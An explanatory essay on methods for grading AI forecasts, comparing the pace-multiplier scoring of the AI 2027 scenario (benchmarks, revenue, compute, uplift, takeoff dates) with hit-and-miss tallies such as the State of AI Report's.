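AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The predicted gain was 85 − 72 = 13 points.
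2. The actual gain was 74.5 − 72 = 2.5 points.
3. The multiplier is 2.5/13, or about 0.19.

This result is sensitive to the starting value. The 72% matches the score OpenAI announced for o3, which Binksmith and colleagues refused to count because o3 had five attempts at each problem. They put the best valid score in May 2025 at 70%. Starting from 70%, the multiplier is 4.5/15, or 0.30, which makes progress look more than 50% faster than starting from 72%.

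By the end of 2025, six months after the forecast date, the best score was 80.9%, which is 68% of the predicted gain.

Predictions about when something will happen are easier to score by comparing times. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in October, after six months. That was three times as long as predicted, so the multiplier is about 0.33.

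For quantities that grow exponentially, the score also depends on whether growth is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, the multiplier (actual growth divided by predicted growth) is 1.16 on a linear scale and 1.09 on a logarithmic scale. The difference is small because the forecast was close, and it increases with the size of the error.

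The same outcome can receive two scores, depending on which version of a forecast is used. The AI Futures Project calculates that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from its April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph it originally shared, which contained an error. Growth was therefore about as fast as the model implied and about a third slower than the published forecast. A scorer should normally use the published forecast, because it was the only one readers had.

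### When the starting value was wrong

AI 2027 also predicted how much AI would speed up AI software research, which the authors call uplift. This prediction did badly, largely because they later lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. A randomised trial by METR found that developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors now think uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year.

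Suppose the scenario started from a speed-up of 1.4 times and predicted 1.6. If the true figures were 1.2 at the start and 1.4 at the end, uplift rose by exactly the predicted 0.2. But measured from the scenario's starting value, it didn't rise at all, and the multiplier is 0. (These numbers are invented.)

One reader found the grade of zero strange because AI seemed to have improved a great deal by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project agreed that uplift had risen significantly in 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh. The grade reflects that AI was less useful to researchers than the scenario assumed, but it doesn't measure the pace of progress.

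### From fifteen multipliers to one

The AI Futures Project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories. This put progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which the project summarises as roughly 65%. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes mainly from compute. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and these, including the forecasts of the world's chip stock, were mostly on pace. The mean across all 15 was 75%, so if the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight averaged 53%.

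The authors prefer the lower figures because compute is less central to their question. They are mostly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, which capability measures address more directly. Someone planning for electricity demand could reasonably prefer the higher figures.

The average affects the dates people infer from the grading. AI 2027 describes a rapid takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, so at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start about 32 months after publication (21/0.65).

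| Pace multiplier | Start of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 |

The same 15 results can therefore put the start almost a year earlier or later. The calculation also assumes a constant pace. The forecasters expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and after allowing for that, they forecast a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029.

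In August 2026, they graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, using 75% as their main figure. But they also changed the set of predictions, removing those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been very slow, and those for compute in late 2025. They graded public and internal uplift separately. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up.

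AI 2027's worst error in the new grading was about public opinion. Like AI Digest's respondents, it predicted that people would become much more concerned about AI, but the poll used for the grading showed no increase.

### Objections to the pace multiplier

A scenario describes one course of events rather than a probability distribution, so we can't tell from a multiplier of 0.65 whether the forecasters were overconfident. That result would be unsurprising if they had given only a 10% chance to progress at least as fast as in the scenario, but a serious failure if they had given it a 90% chance.

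AI 2027's authors expected slower progress than their scenario describes. In the scenario, AI becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task better and more cheaply than a company's best engineer, in March 2027. Lifland's median for this was 2030. A May 2025 update in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) says that he had lengthened his timelines further but still gave a substantial probability to 2027. March 2027 is 23 months after publication and mid-2030 is about 62, so his median implied less than 0.4 times the scenario's pace, which is much slower than 0.65.

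Even a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct should expect a multiplier below 1 for a scenario built from the most likely steps. Suppose a scenario has four stages, each with a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. If every stage takes its most likely length, the total is 24 months. But the chance of that is only 13%, and the median total is 36 months, which gives a multiplier of 0.67. Real timelines are often skewed in this way, because delays can be long but no stage can take less than zero time.

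The authors reply that the multiplier is only one of their forecasting methods and complements the others. They write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and adjust their expectations. They publish their probabilities separately, and these don't simply follow the multiplier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon data. After the August regrading, he made his forecast only one month earlier because of the multiplier.

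That is a fair defence of using the multiplier to update a forecast, but not of using it to measure accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires scoring the forecasters' published probabilities, most of which are for years that haven't come yet.

The choice of weights is harder to defend, because the authors made it after they knew the results. They did report the averages they liked less, explain why, and release the individual predictions so that others could weight them differently. Their choice also made the scenario look worse, which suggests they weren't trying to flatter themselves. Still, reporting a single figure near 65% leaves out the range of 58% to 84%.

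Scores near a benchmark's ceiling are also hard to forecast, because the last points are often the hardest to gain and some may be impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, below the 85% that AI 2027 forecast for mid-2025.

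Models can score above this limit, because OpenAI also found that they had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the expected answer can pass a faulty test. But the limit still makes 0.19 a poor measure of how fast AI was improving at programming. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, based on estimates that only 5% to 10% of all the problems contained errors.

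The forecasters had few other options. Time horizons become difficult to measure as AI improves, and many of the harder benchmarks they now follow didn't exist when they wrote the scenario.

The AI Futures Project also judged the scenario's descriptions of events and considered most of them on pace. Judging these takes more interpretation than scoring the numbers. For example, the project counted AI's ability to help with biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader of the project's post objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing the higher level.

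### Counting hits and misses

Many forecasters keep a simpler record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and later marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

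These totals can't show whether the forecasts were good, because the forecasts didn't include a probability for each event. The table shows how many hits to expect for different average probabilities.

| Average chance of each event | Expected hits out of 69 | Actual hits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 33 |
| 48% | 33 | 33 |
| 70% | 48 | 33 |

In the first case, the forecasters were very good at spotting unlikely events, but in the last they would have done better by picking at random from a list of equally likely predictions. They note that most of their predictions are about unusual events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison, and that predicting nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers little.

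A tally also favors cautious forecasters. Suppose one forecaster predicts ten events that each have a 90% chance, and nine happen. Another predicts ten that each have a 20% chance, and four happen. The first has more than twice as many hits but did only as well as expected, while the second had a 12% chance of getting four or more. Cotra's high-end tasks for 2026 had no clear hits by August, so they would score badly in a tally, but she had given each only a 20% chance.

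Marking predictions as partly correct requires another judgement. Partials are meant for predictions that were right in direction but failed a specific condition. One prediction from 2025 was that opposition to data centres would sway certain US elections in 2026. The authors marked it as a partial before the November elections, so it got half credit before its outcome was known. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the success rate is 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half.

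The forecasters grade their own predictions but publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can disagree. For example, they counted the prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the US leaders on a major leaderboard as a hit because Kimi K3 came first on a ranking for web development. They note that this was one task and not overall leadership. A stricter scorer could call the prediction only partly correct.

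In most of their misses, they got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018, they predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A tally counts this forecast only as a miss, while a pace multiplier would be about 0.25, because the event took four years instead of one. The tally is more useful to someone who had to act within the year, but someone who wanted to know where policy was heading would learn more from the multiplier.
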